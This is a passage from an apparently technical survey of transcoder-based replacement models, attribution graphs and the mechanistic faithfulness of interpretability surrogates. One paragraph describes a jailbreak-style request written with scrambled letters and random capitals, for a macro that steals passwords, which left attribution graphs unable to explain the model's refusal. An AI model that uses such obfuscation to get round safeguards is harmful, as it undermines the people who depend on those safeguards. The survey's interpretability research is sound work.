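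The new method also did not gather concepts into fewer features. In a comparison on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five SAE features did very slightly worse with the new method across 60 families of concepts. That test used only one pair of SAEs, and the GPT-2 results all come from a single layer.

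## Replacement models made of transcoders, with error terms

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't show how the features there produce the features in the next layer, because the MLP in between mixes them through thousands of nonlinear units. A transcoder can replace that MLP with sparse features, and doing this for every MLP in a language model gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

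### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define it as

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ′ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the MLP's input, z the list of feature activations (nearly all zero) and ĥ′ the predicted output. They used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen-3 family of language models, whose activations have between 1,024 and 5,120 numbers.

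Ameisen and colleagues mainly used cross-layer transcoders, whose features also write to every later layer. For layer ℓ,

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) contains the directions that features from layer ℓ′ write to layer ℓ. All the layers train together on the loss

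sum over ℓ of ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ · sum over ℓ and i of tanh(c · ‖w_i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

where y^ℓ is the real MLP output and w_i^ℓ joins all the directions that feature i writes. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so every clearly active feature costs about the same, and the penalty roughly counts active features. The factor ‖w_i^ℓ‖ prevents training from evading the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening its output directions to compensate.

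| Original model | Features in the largest transcoder | L0 per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The error is a normalised average over the layers. The Haiku transcoder leaves almost twice as large a share unexplained, even though it has three times as many features and uses more of them on each token.

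Cross-layer features shorten explanations. Many networks amplify the same piece of information in layer after layer. When the research model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the answer was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. However, a cross-layer feature can also skip steps that the original network takes. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. They still found cross-layer transcoders at least as good as per-layer ones trained with the same amount of compute.

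### Running the model on transcoders alone

The full replacement model replaces all the MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions and leaves attention unchanged. Errors therefore pass forward from layer to layer. On test prompts, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model 50% of the time.

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately made this test hard. They took random prompts from a public collection of text and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes tokens that almost any model would get right, such as the second half of a common phrase, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher than 50%. Larger transcoders agreed more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones.

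### A version for one prompt

A surrogate that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they want to study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP output, every attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and every normalisation denominator (a number by which the model divides an activation to control its size).
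2. Replace each MLP with the transcoders' prediction.
3. At every layer and token position, add an *error term* equal to the recorded MLP output minus the prediction.
4. Hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

Like an SAE's error term, the error term here is the difference between the original output and the prediction. Adding it makes every layer's output, and therefore the final output, match the original model's exactly. This match is not evidence of fidelity, because the error terms guarantee it however bad the transcoders are.

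Suppose an MLP computes x², and the prompt gives it x = 4. One transcoder has learned 3x, and another always outputs zero.

| Surrogate | Prediction at x = 4 | Error term | Output at x = 4 | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | – | – | 16 | 25 |
| Transcoder that computes 3x | 12 | 4 | 16 | 19 |
| Transcoder that outputs 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Both local models match the original exactly at x = 4, including the one whose transcoder does nothing. They differ only when the input changes and the error term stays fixed. Hanna and Ameisen describe the local model as identical to the original only on the given input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also attributes the exact match to the error terms. To find out whether the local model also works like the original internally, researchers have to perturb its features and compare the effects.

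### Attribution graphs

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the local model much easier to analyse. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active, so each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An *attribution graph* displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

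A(s→t) = aₛ · sum over ℓ of dₛ,ℓᵀ J_ℓ eₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ,ℓ the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and eₜ the direction that t reads. J_ℓ is the linear map that carries information from layer ℓ to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The sum covers the layers from that of s up to the one just before t. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

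In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and then through features for saying "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

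Hanna and Ameisen used such graphs to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. The 14-billion-parameter model continues the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Its graph contains features for "accountant", a word the model has not yet written, which feed into features for saying "an". Switching off such features made "an" less likely on prompts where it was the correct article. The planning features carried only a small share of the total influence in the graphs, probably because most of it goes to recognising that some article is needed. Researchers can therefore use a graph to answer a narrow question even when the relevant features make up little of it.

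### Replacement and completeness scores

Because error terms make the replacement model's outputs always match the original's, researchers measure what the transcoders miss by how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the weights of the edges into each node to sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

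- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes.
- The *completeness score* takes the share of each node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

An example graph has one token, two features, one error node and one output. Feature 1 gets all its input from the token. Feature 2 gets 0.7 of its input from feature 1 and 0.3 from the error node. The output gets 0.8 of its input from feature 2 and 0.2 from feature 1.

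| Path to the output | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → feature 1 → output | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
| Token → feature 1 → feature 2 → output | 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Error node → feature 2 → output | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

The replacement score is 0.20 + 0.56 = 0.76. For completeness, feature 1 has an influence of 0.76 and feature 2 an influence of 0.8. If the output itself counts with a weight of 1, the score is

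(1 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / (0.76 + 0.8 + 1) = 0.91

Without the output node it would be 0.85.

Completeness measures the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, whereas the replacement score falls with every step at which an error enters. If that share is 80% for every node, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length. The replacement score is 0.64 if every path passes through two such nodes and 0.41 if every path passes through four.

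This probably explains most of the difference between two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The errors entering at each node are about equally large, but per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths. These figures come from a single prompt. On average over 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the scores more than any other change, and each further increase in the number of features helped less.

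Both scores use absolute values, so two features contributing +5 and −5 count as strong influences even though they cancel. A feature also counts as explained whether or not anyone can correctly say what it represents.

### Pruning a graph until someone can read it

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then do the same for edges, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, and lowers completeness by about 20%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges.

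Researchers score a pruned graph by treating the removed nodes as errors. This puts the tradeoff between fidelity and simplicity on a single scale. The figures below are for one prompt, in which the model has to complete the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
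| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the number of nodes from 236 to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04. Reducing it from 55 to 27 removes only 28 nodes, compared with 99, but lowers completeness by 0.12 because the nodes left by that stage matter more.

The diagrams that most readers see are simpler still. Researchers group related nodes by hand, such as three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, and leave out parts they consider uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because the diagrams often omit necessary but dull components, such as features for "this is a math problem". The scores therefore apply to a more complicated explanation than the one in the diagram.

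A larger transcoder doesn't always make a graph easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would leave more of the computation in the error terms.

### What the graphs leave out

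Error nodes kept Ameisen and colleagues from tracing why a model refused one request. They had written the request, for a macro that finds and steals passwords, with scrambled letters and random capitals. On the scrambled words, almost all the nodes in the graph were error nodes, so the graph did not show what had activated the refusal features. Transcoders are likely to do badly on prompts like this one, which are unlike typical text. This is a serious weakness for safety research, since people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

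The graph shows error nodes, but it doesn't show the effect of freezing attention. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and its graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, an attention component is known to do this by attending to a word that followed an earlier "Aunt".

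The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features active on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Such a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still miss the main part of the computation, because the scores measure only what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

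Graphs also show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about a familiar person. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher would have to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

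### Replications in open models

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training one for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Their transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variance, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. They tried to train directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable, so they used reconstruction error as a substitute.

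In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and found that this substitute is imperfect. The middle layers were much harder to reconstruct than the others. With ten active features per layer, FVU was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 but below 4% in the last layer. They therefore gave each token 360 active features in total and let training determine how to divide them among the 36 layers. Most of the layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14, and the last received fewer than one on average. The table compares three cross-layer transcoders on the same 100 prompts.

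| How training limits active features | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on active features (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| 360 shared among the layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU transcoder had the worst FVU but a better replacement score than the one with ten features per layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the better score to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence through the graph.

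Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders explain about as much variance as those of Draye and colleagues, but their replacement scores are around 0.6 instead of 0.8. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the transcoders are worse. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and the Llama model has 16, so errors can enter at more steps. Zhuo and colleagues also chose difficult prompts, where the model was right but not very confident, and the correct token was rare and had not appeared earlier. One of Draye and colleagues' graphs, with a replacement score of 0.77, is for the much easier prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'.

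In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extended the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image by removing noise in four steps. They trained separate transcoders for the model's text and image activations and gave them the current step number as an input. Without it, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. As with language models, the local replacement model leaves the output unchanged by construction. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, so it covers much less of the output than a graph for a next token. The graphs also cover only 16 of the model's 57 blocks. Pruning keeps every error node, so a reader can still see where the transcoders were inaccurate.

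### Replacing only what fine-tuning changed

A researcher who wants to know what additional training did to a model doesn't need to explain the whole model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that had learned to reason at length before answering. They kept the base model's MLPs and trained a transcoder at each layer to supply the difference:

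base MLP(x) + transcoder(x) ≈ reasoning model's MLP(x)

They call these transcoders *adapters*. Everything outside the MLPs comes from the reasoning model. There are no error terms, so errors carry forward into later layers. The table shows how often each model's top token differed from the reasoning model's, over five million tokens of text that the reasoning model generated.

| Model | Disagreement |
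|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, plus adapters with L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% |
| The same, plus adapters with L0 of 10 | 9.2% |
| The same, with its MLPs retrained instead | 8.5% |

L0 here is the average per layer, so with 28 layers the sparsest adapters use about three features per token across the whole model. The last row gives a realistic limit, because the adapters and the retrained MLPs both learned from another model's reasoning text, and the denser adapters come close to it. With adapters, the model wrote coherent answers thousands of tokens long and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added.

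Hu and colleagues also used the adapters to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features. Removing these features shortened the answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

The surrogate gets this close with so few features because the base model's MLPs still run inside it, leaving less for the features to explain. Those MLPs remain as opaque as before, but the disagreement rate doesn't reflect this. That is acceptable for studying what reasoning training changed, but it would be misleading for studying how the model does algebra.

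### Why agreement ranges from 50% to 99%

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how Qwen-3 models store facts from a conversation, update them and use them later. Their replacement models, built from per-layer transcoders, chose the same top token as the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, a far higher rate than anyone else has reported.

| Study | What the transcoders replace | Error terms | Test tokens | Agreement |
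|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs | No | Correct predictions with under 80% confidence | 50% |
| Hu and colleagues | The change in the MLPs | No | All tokens in the model's own reasoning | 86.4% to 90.8% |
| Mao and colleagues | All MLPs | Not specified | The next token after a fixed template | 97.3% to 98.7% |

The choice of test tokens alone can produce a large difference in measured agreement. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones, and 70% of tokens in ordinary text are easy. Its agreement is 84% on ordinary text and 50% on a test of only hard tokens. Even the base model, with no adapters, agreed with the reasoning model on 61% of the tokens that Hu and colleagues used.

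Mao and colleagues' prompts leave little room for disagreement. Some end just before the model has to choose one of four commands: add, update, delete or none. With 150 prompts for each model size, the reported rates correspond to two to four mismatches each.

The error terms matter more. Mao and colleagues include them in the local replacement models they use to build their graphs, but don't say whether they also included them when measuring agreement. If they did, the error terms guaranteed a near-perfect match, and rounding could explain the few exceptions. The KL divergence was below 0.003, which would be remarkably low without error terms because transcoders' reconstruction errors can compound across layers, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

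One of the paper's conclusions depends on this. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, Mao and colleagues found features that affect the choice of command but none that detectably affect the extraction of facts. They cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out that the transcoders simply missed those features. That argument works only if the transcoders achieved the agreement without error terms, and even then only for prompts like these. Repeating the test without error terms would show whether the agreement holds.

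## When a surrogate fits well but computes the answer differently

Even 98% agreement without error terms would not show that transcoders work the way the original MLPs do. Two sorting programs can put every list in the same order using different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) discusses *mechanistic faithfulness*, the degree to which a surrogate reaches its answers by the same internal steps as the original network. A surrogate that lacks it can be accurate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones, where its steps produce a different answer from the network's.

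Olah considers this a greater danger for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and the description is valid if its features are understandable and add up to the activation, even if it makes the network's computation awkward to follow. A transcoder describes how a layer turns its input into its output. If it works differently from the layer, that description is false, even when its features are understandable and its error on typical inputs is small. But SAE features can also mislead when they mix concepts, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed.

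A per-layer transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the network's, because it has to match the network's activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But a transcoder can still compute a layer's output differently from the MLP, and a cross-layer transcoder can also divide the computation among the layers differently.

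### Memorising a repeated input

Olah's example of a difference within one layer is a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU units per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learns almost exactly these units. Olah then replaced 5% of the training examples with a single vector p, which has ones in its first three positions and zeros everywhere else. This time the transcoder learned an extra feature,

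ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which responds to p and writes p to the output. The ordinary features for the first three positions changed so that they stayed inactive on p. The network itself treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

The penalty on active features explains why. The faithful solution needs three active features to process p, while the memorising solution needs one. With λ = 2 and b = 5, for example, the extra feature's activation on p is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, which gives exactly the right output. It stays inactive unless the first three inputs add up to more than 2.5, which random examples hardly ever do. If it is the only feature active near p, the two models compare as follows:

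| First three inputs | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

Someone studying this transcoder would conclude that each output depends on all three inputs, when it really depends on only one.

Whether such a feature formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, so more of one could make up for less of the other. Olah describes these results as very preliminary. A feature like this would be perfectly faithful if the network had also memorised p, and language models very likely do memorise some of their training data.

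Something similar may happen with arithmetic. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* reports that its transcoders broke addition down into features for single facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and can add them with simple transformations. The transcoder's lookup table needs a huge number of features to give correct answers, and it misses that structure.

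### Skipping a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines differences between layers. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that two inputs differ. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

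i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The values of g and h depend on c and d in the same way, so i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty, its only active features were eight in the first layer. Four of them were each active for one of the four inputs whose answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four were each active when one of the pairs was equal, and cancelled the matching intermediate values. A graph built from this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, whereas the network's answer depends on e, f, g and h, and cutting their connection to the second layer breaks it. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to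 later layers, recovered both steps.

In the online discussion of this work, a reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network give different answers. A simplified version of the shortcut provides one. Four features of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

one for each choice of signs, add up to the correct value of i on all 16 inputs. Now let a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1. In the network, e is 2, so i is 1, which means "true" even though c and d are equal. The shortcut gives 0. It is right about the logic but wrong about the network, so a researcher who relied on it would expect the network to handle this input better than it does.

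### Why writing to another layer costs so little

The transcoder skips the second layer because adding a feature there would increase the penalty more than having an existing feature write to one more layer. The table shows the penalty for writing to two layers under several rules for limiting active features, assuming that a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each layer it affects. The tanh rows apply tanh to twice the length.

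| What training counts | One feature, one layer | One feature, two layers | Two features, one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features (TopK) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Length of all the feature's output vectors joined together | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| tanh of that length | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.93 |
| Sum of the separate lengths | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh of that sum | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.93 |

Concatenating two vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √2, and concatenating N of them gives length √N, whereas the penalty for N separate features is N. The loss that Ameisen and colleagues use corresponds to the third row, where writing to a second layer adds 0.03 to the penalty and activating a second feature adds 0.96.

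One proposed remedy is to measure the length for each layer separately and add the results, as in the fourth row, so that writing to another layer is penalized as much as adding a new feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) had already described both options in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They preferred the sum for finding features specific to one layer, and the joined length for describing a whole model with as few active features as possible. They also warned that features spanning several layers would probably give a causal account that differs from how the network actually works.

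Jakob Hansen tried the sum while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models, and saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. This may be because the extra length still adds almost nothing to the penalty inside a tanh once a feature is clearly active, as the last row of the table shows. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but could still hide steps within that range.

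### Signs of skipping in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true steps a language model takes, so the evidence for language models is indirect. The XOR researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly to make the comparison fair, the number was about the same in every layer.

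They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B from existing transcoders, using memorised texts, handwritten prompts and passages from the internet. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the direct contributions to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders they built up steadily from layer to layer.

A shift towards early layers can mean that the transcoder is skipping steps, but it also happens when cross-layer features merge repeated copies of the same information, as in Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example. But the per-layer graph for that prompt also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforcing each other in later layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange, so it is unfaithful if the exchange happens in the network.

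The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph traces this to two groups of features, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds some memorised detail. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features and connects the answer mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply looks the text up.

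The researchers tested the verb-list features on new prompts. The features were active in 11 of 20 prompts that contained such lists and in none of 20 controls. When the researchers pushed against these features, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and it made a similar change in an invented licence. So the features correspond to directions that affect the model's grammar in general. This supports the per-layer account, but it doesn't prove that the model normally relies on those directions to complete the MIT licence. The researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be correct here, and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

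### Does the route matter if the answers are right?

One commenter on the XOR example objected that a single layer can compute the whole function, so it may not matter whether the transcoder uses one layer or two. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the network has two steps, and that the transcoder is meant to show how the network solves the task, not merely to reproduce its outputs.

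Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange thinks faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. One network might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. They would give the same answer on every input, but an accurate description of how one multiplies would be wrong for the other.

Much of this disagreement goes away once researchers specify which questions they want to answer with the surrogate. Either account of multiplication predicts the outputs, but only one is right about what happens when someone changes an intermediate result. Researchers need to know about the intermediate steps when they use a graph to edit a model, or to check whether it really performs the calculation it writes out. They also can't test every input, and knowing the mechanism is one of the few ways to predict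 what the model will do on inputs they haven't tested.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether surrogates that match a network on familiar inputs also match it on new ones. They simplified the attention steps rather than the MLPs. In an attention step, each token has a query vector and a key vector. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information the step brings in from that token.

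Their main network was a two-layer transformer trained on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. It had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The researchers made three kinds of surrogate by changing the second attention step:

- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most in 1,000 training sequences.
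- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They directed all the attention to the best-matching token, which required no data.

With only four of the 32 directions, the surrogate made the same prediction as the network nearly 100% of the time on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the network was still almost perfect, but the surrogate often disagreed with it. The network finds the right opening bracket by tracking the nesting depth. The simplified queries and keys preserved whether the depth was odd or even but lost some finer detail, so the surrogates often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one.

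Even when Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences from the training distribution, almost all of them had patterns absent from the training set, and the surrogates did about as badly on them as on long sequences with new patterns. The nearly perfect score therefore came from an unusually easy test set, which contained only short sequences.

Deeper nesting differed more clearly from the training data, and the network's accuracy fell to about 75%. A surrogate with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12 in some cases where the network succeeded, so it made the network's generalisation look worse than it was. The surrogate that directed all attention to one token matched the network well on every other test, but it was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting, so it made the network look better than it was, as the XOR shortcut did.

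Friedman and colleagues then repeated the test on networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code, and on networks that translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Were the surrogates less faithful on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Java | JavaScript, PHP and Go | Yes (p ≤ 0.005) |
| Java with up to three levels of brackets | Java with more levels | No clear difference |
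| Instructions | New combinations with the verb "jump" | No clear difference |
| Short instructions | Longer instructions | Slightly |

In the code networks, the difference was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying a single attention component to 16 of its 64 directions reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the network had predicted correctly. This component seems to copy earlier words by a mechanism like the one that completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The difference was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

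Choosing the directions or clusters from more varied data might close some of these gaps, but the surrogate could still lose a feature that matters for generalisation if that feature accounts for little of the variance. The experiments simplified only one attention component at a time in small networks, so replacing many parts at once could have larger effects.

### Perturbing the network and the surrogate

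A more direct test of mechanism is to make the same change inside both models and compare the results. In one of several such tests on the cross-layer transcoders of their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts and switched off every feature in the attribution graph, one at a time, recording how much the activation of each later feature changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, though a rank correlation doesn't test whether the graph gets the size of the effects right.

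They also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They added a small vector to the activations of both this model and the original, or changed an earlier feature, and measured how activations shifted in later layers. They froze the attention patterns in both models and included error terms in the local replacement model, so the two matched exactly before the change.

One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two shifts of equal size that point 37 degrees apart would give these figures. Over subsequent layers, the direction of the shift became gradually less accurate, and its size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model keeps rescaling its activations and the local replacement model doesn't. Larger transcoders did slightly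 worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better.

Per-layer transcoders did not do clearly better than cross-layer ones. Their cosine similarity was about the same, and their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest transcoders it then grew slightly faster. The test therefore gave little sign that cross-layer transcoders skip steps that per-layer ones preserve. It could have missed such a difference, because it measures the combined effect of a change on the activations, which can be similar even when the paths in the graph are not.

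These results suggest that short links in a graph deserve more confidence than long chains. Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, such as "feature A activates feature B", and test the important ones by intervening in the original model. Many of these tests confirmed the hypothesis, even though the surrogate matched the original model poorly several layers after a change.

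### Matching Jacobians

Training could also penalise a transcoder for responding differently from the MLP to changes in its input. The *Jacobian* of a layer at a given input is the table of rates at which each output changes when each input changes. For the absolute-value network at p, the nine entries for the first three inputs and outputs are ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. For the memorising transcoder with λ = 2, these nine entries are all 2. The cosine similarity between the two sets of entries is 0.58, even though the outputs at p are identical.

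For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is also a sum with one term for each active unit, which multiplies the unit's output weights by its input weights. It therefore summarises the layer's mechanism in a form that doesn't depend on the order of the units or on how each one divides its strength between its input and output weights. Olah proposes *Jacobian matching*, which adds this term to the transcoder's loss:

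‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing the full table takes a lot of compute for a large model. During training, we can instead pick a random vector v and compare J_MLP v with J_transcoder v, which are approximately the changes in the two outputs when the input moves slightly along v. The squared difference, averaged over many random vectors, is proportional to the full penalty.

In the absolute-value example, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features for the first three positions were still slightly off. A transcoder could match the Jacobian while keeping an ordinary sparsity penalty low by learning features with large weights and very negative constants. These features contribute a lot to the Jacobian but are barely active, so they add little to the penalty. Olah reports that a tanh penalty helps because it comes closer to counting active features.

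Transcoders for real models are far from a match. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B, nearly all of it from features that copy single neurons. In the 18-layer model, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the similarity seemed to fall as transcoders grew. The design is partly responsible, because with 50 active features, a transcoder's output can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, whereas an MLP can respond in many more. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the features with small linear maps, only a few of which are active on any input. Each map can respond in dozens or hundreds of directions. The similarity was substantially higher at the same L0, but it was harder to interpret what the maps did.

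An exact match to the Jacobian may not be desirable either. Suppose a network spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. When the concept is present, all ten are active and each adds a term to the Jacobian. Olah expects the result to contain one strong pattern for the concept and nine weak ones left over from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would need extra features to reproduce the nine weak patterns, which have nothing to do with the concept. Olah therefore recommends a closer match than transcoders have now, but not an exact one, and gives no target value.

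## Surrogates built from the network's own neurons and weights

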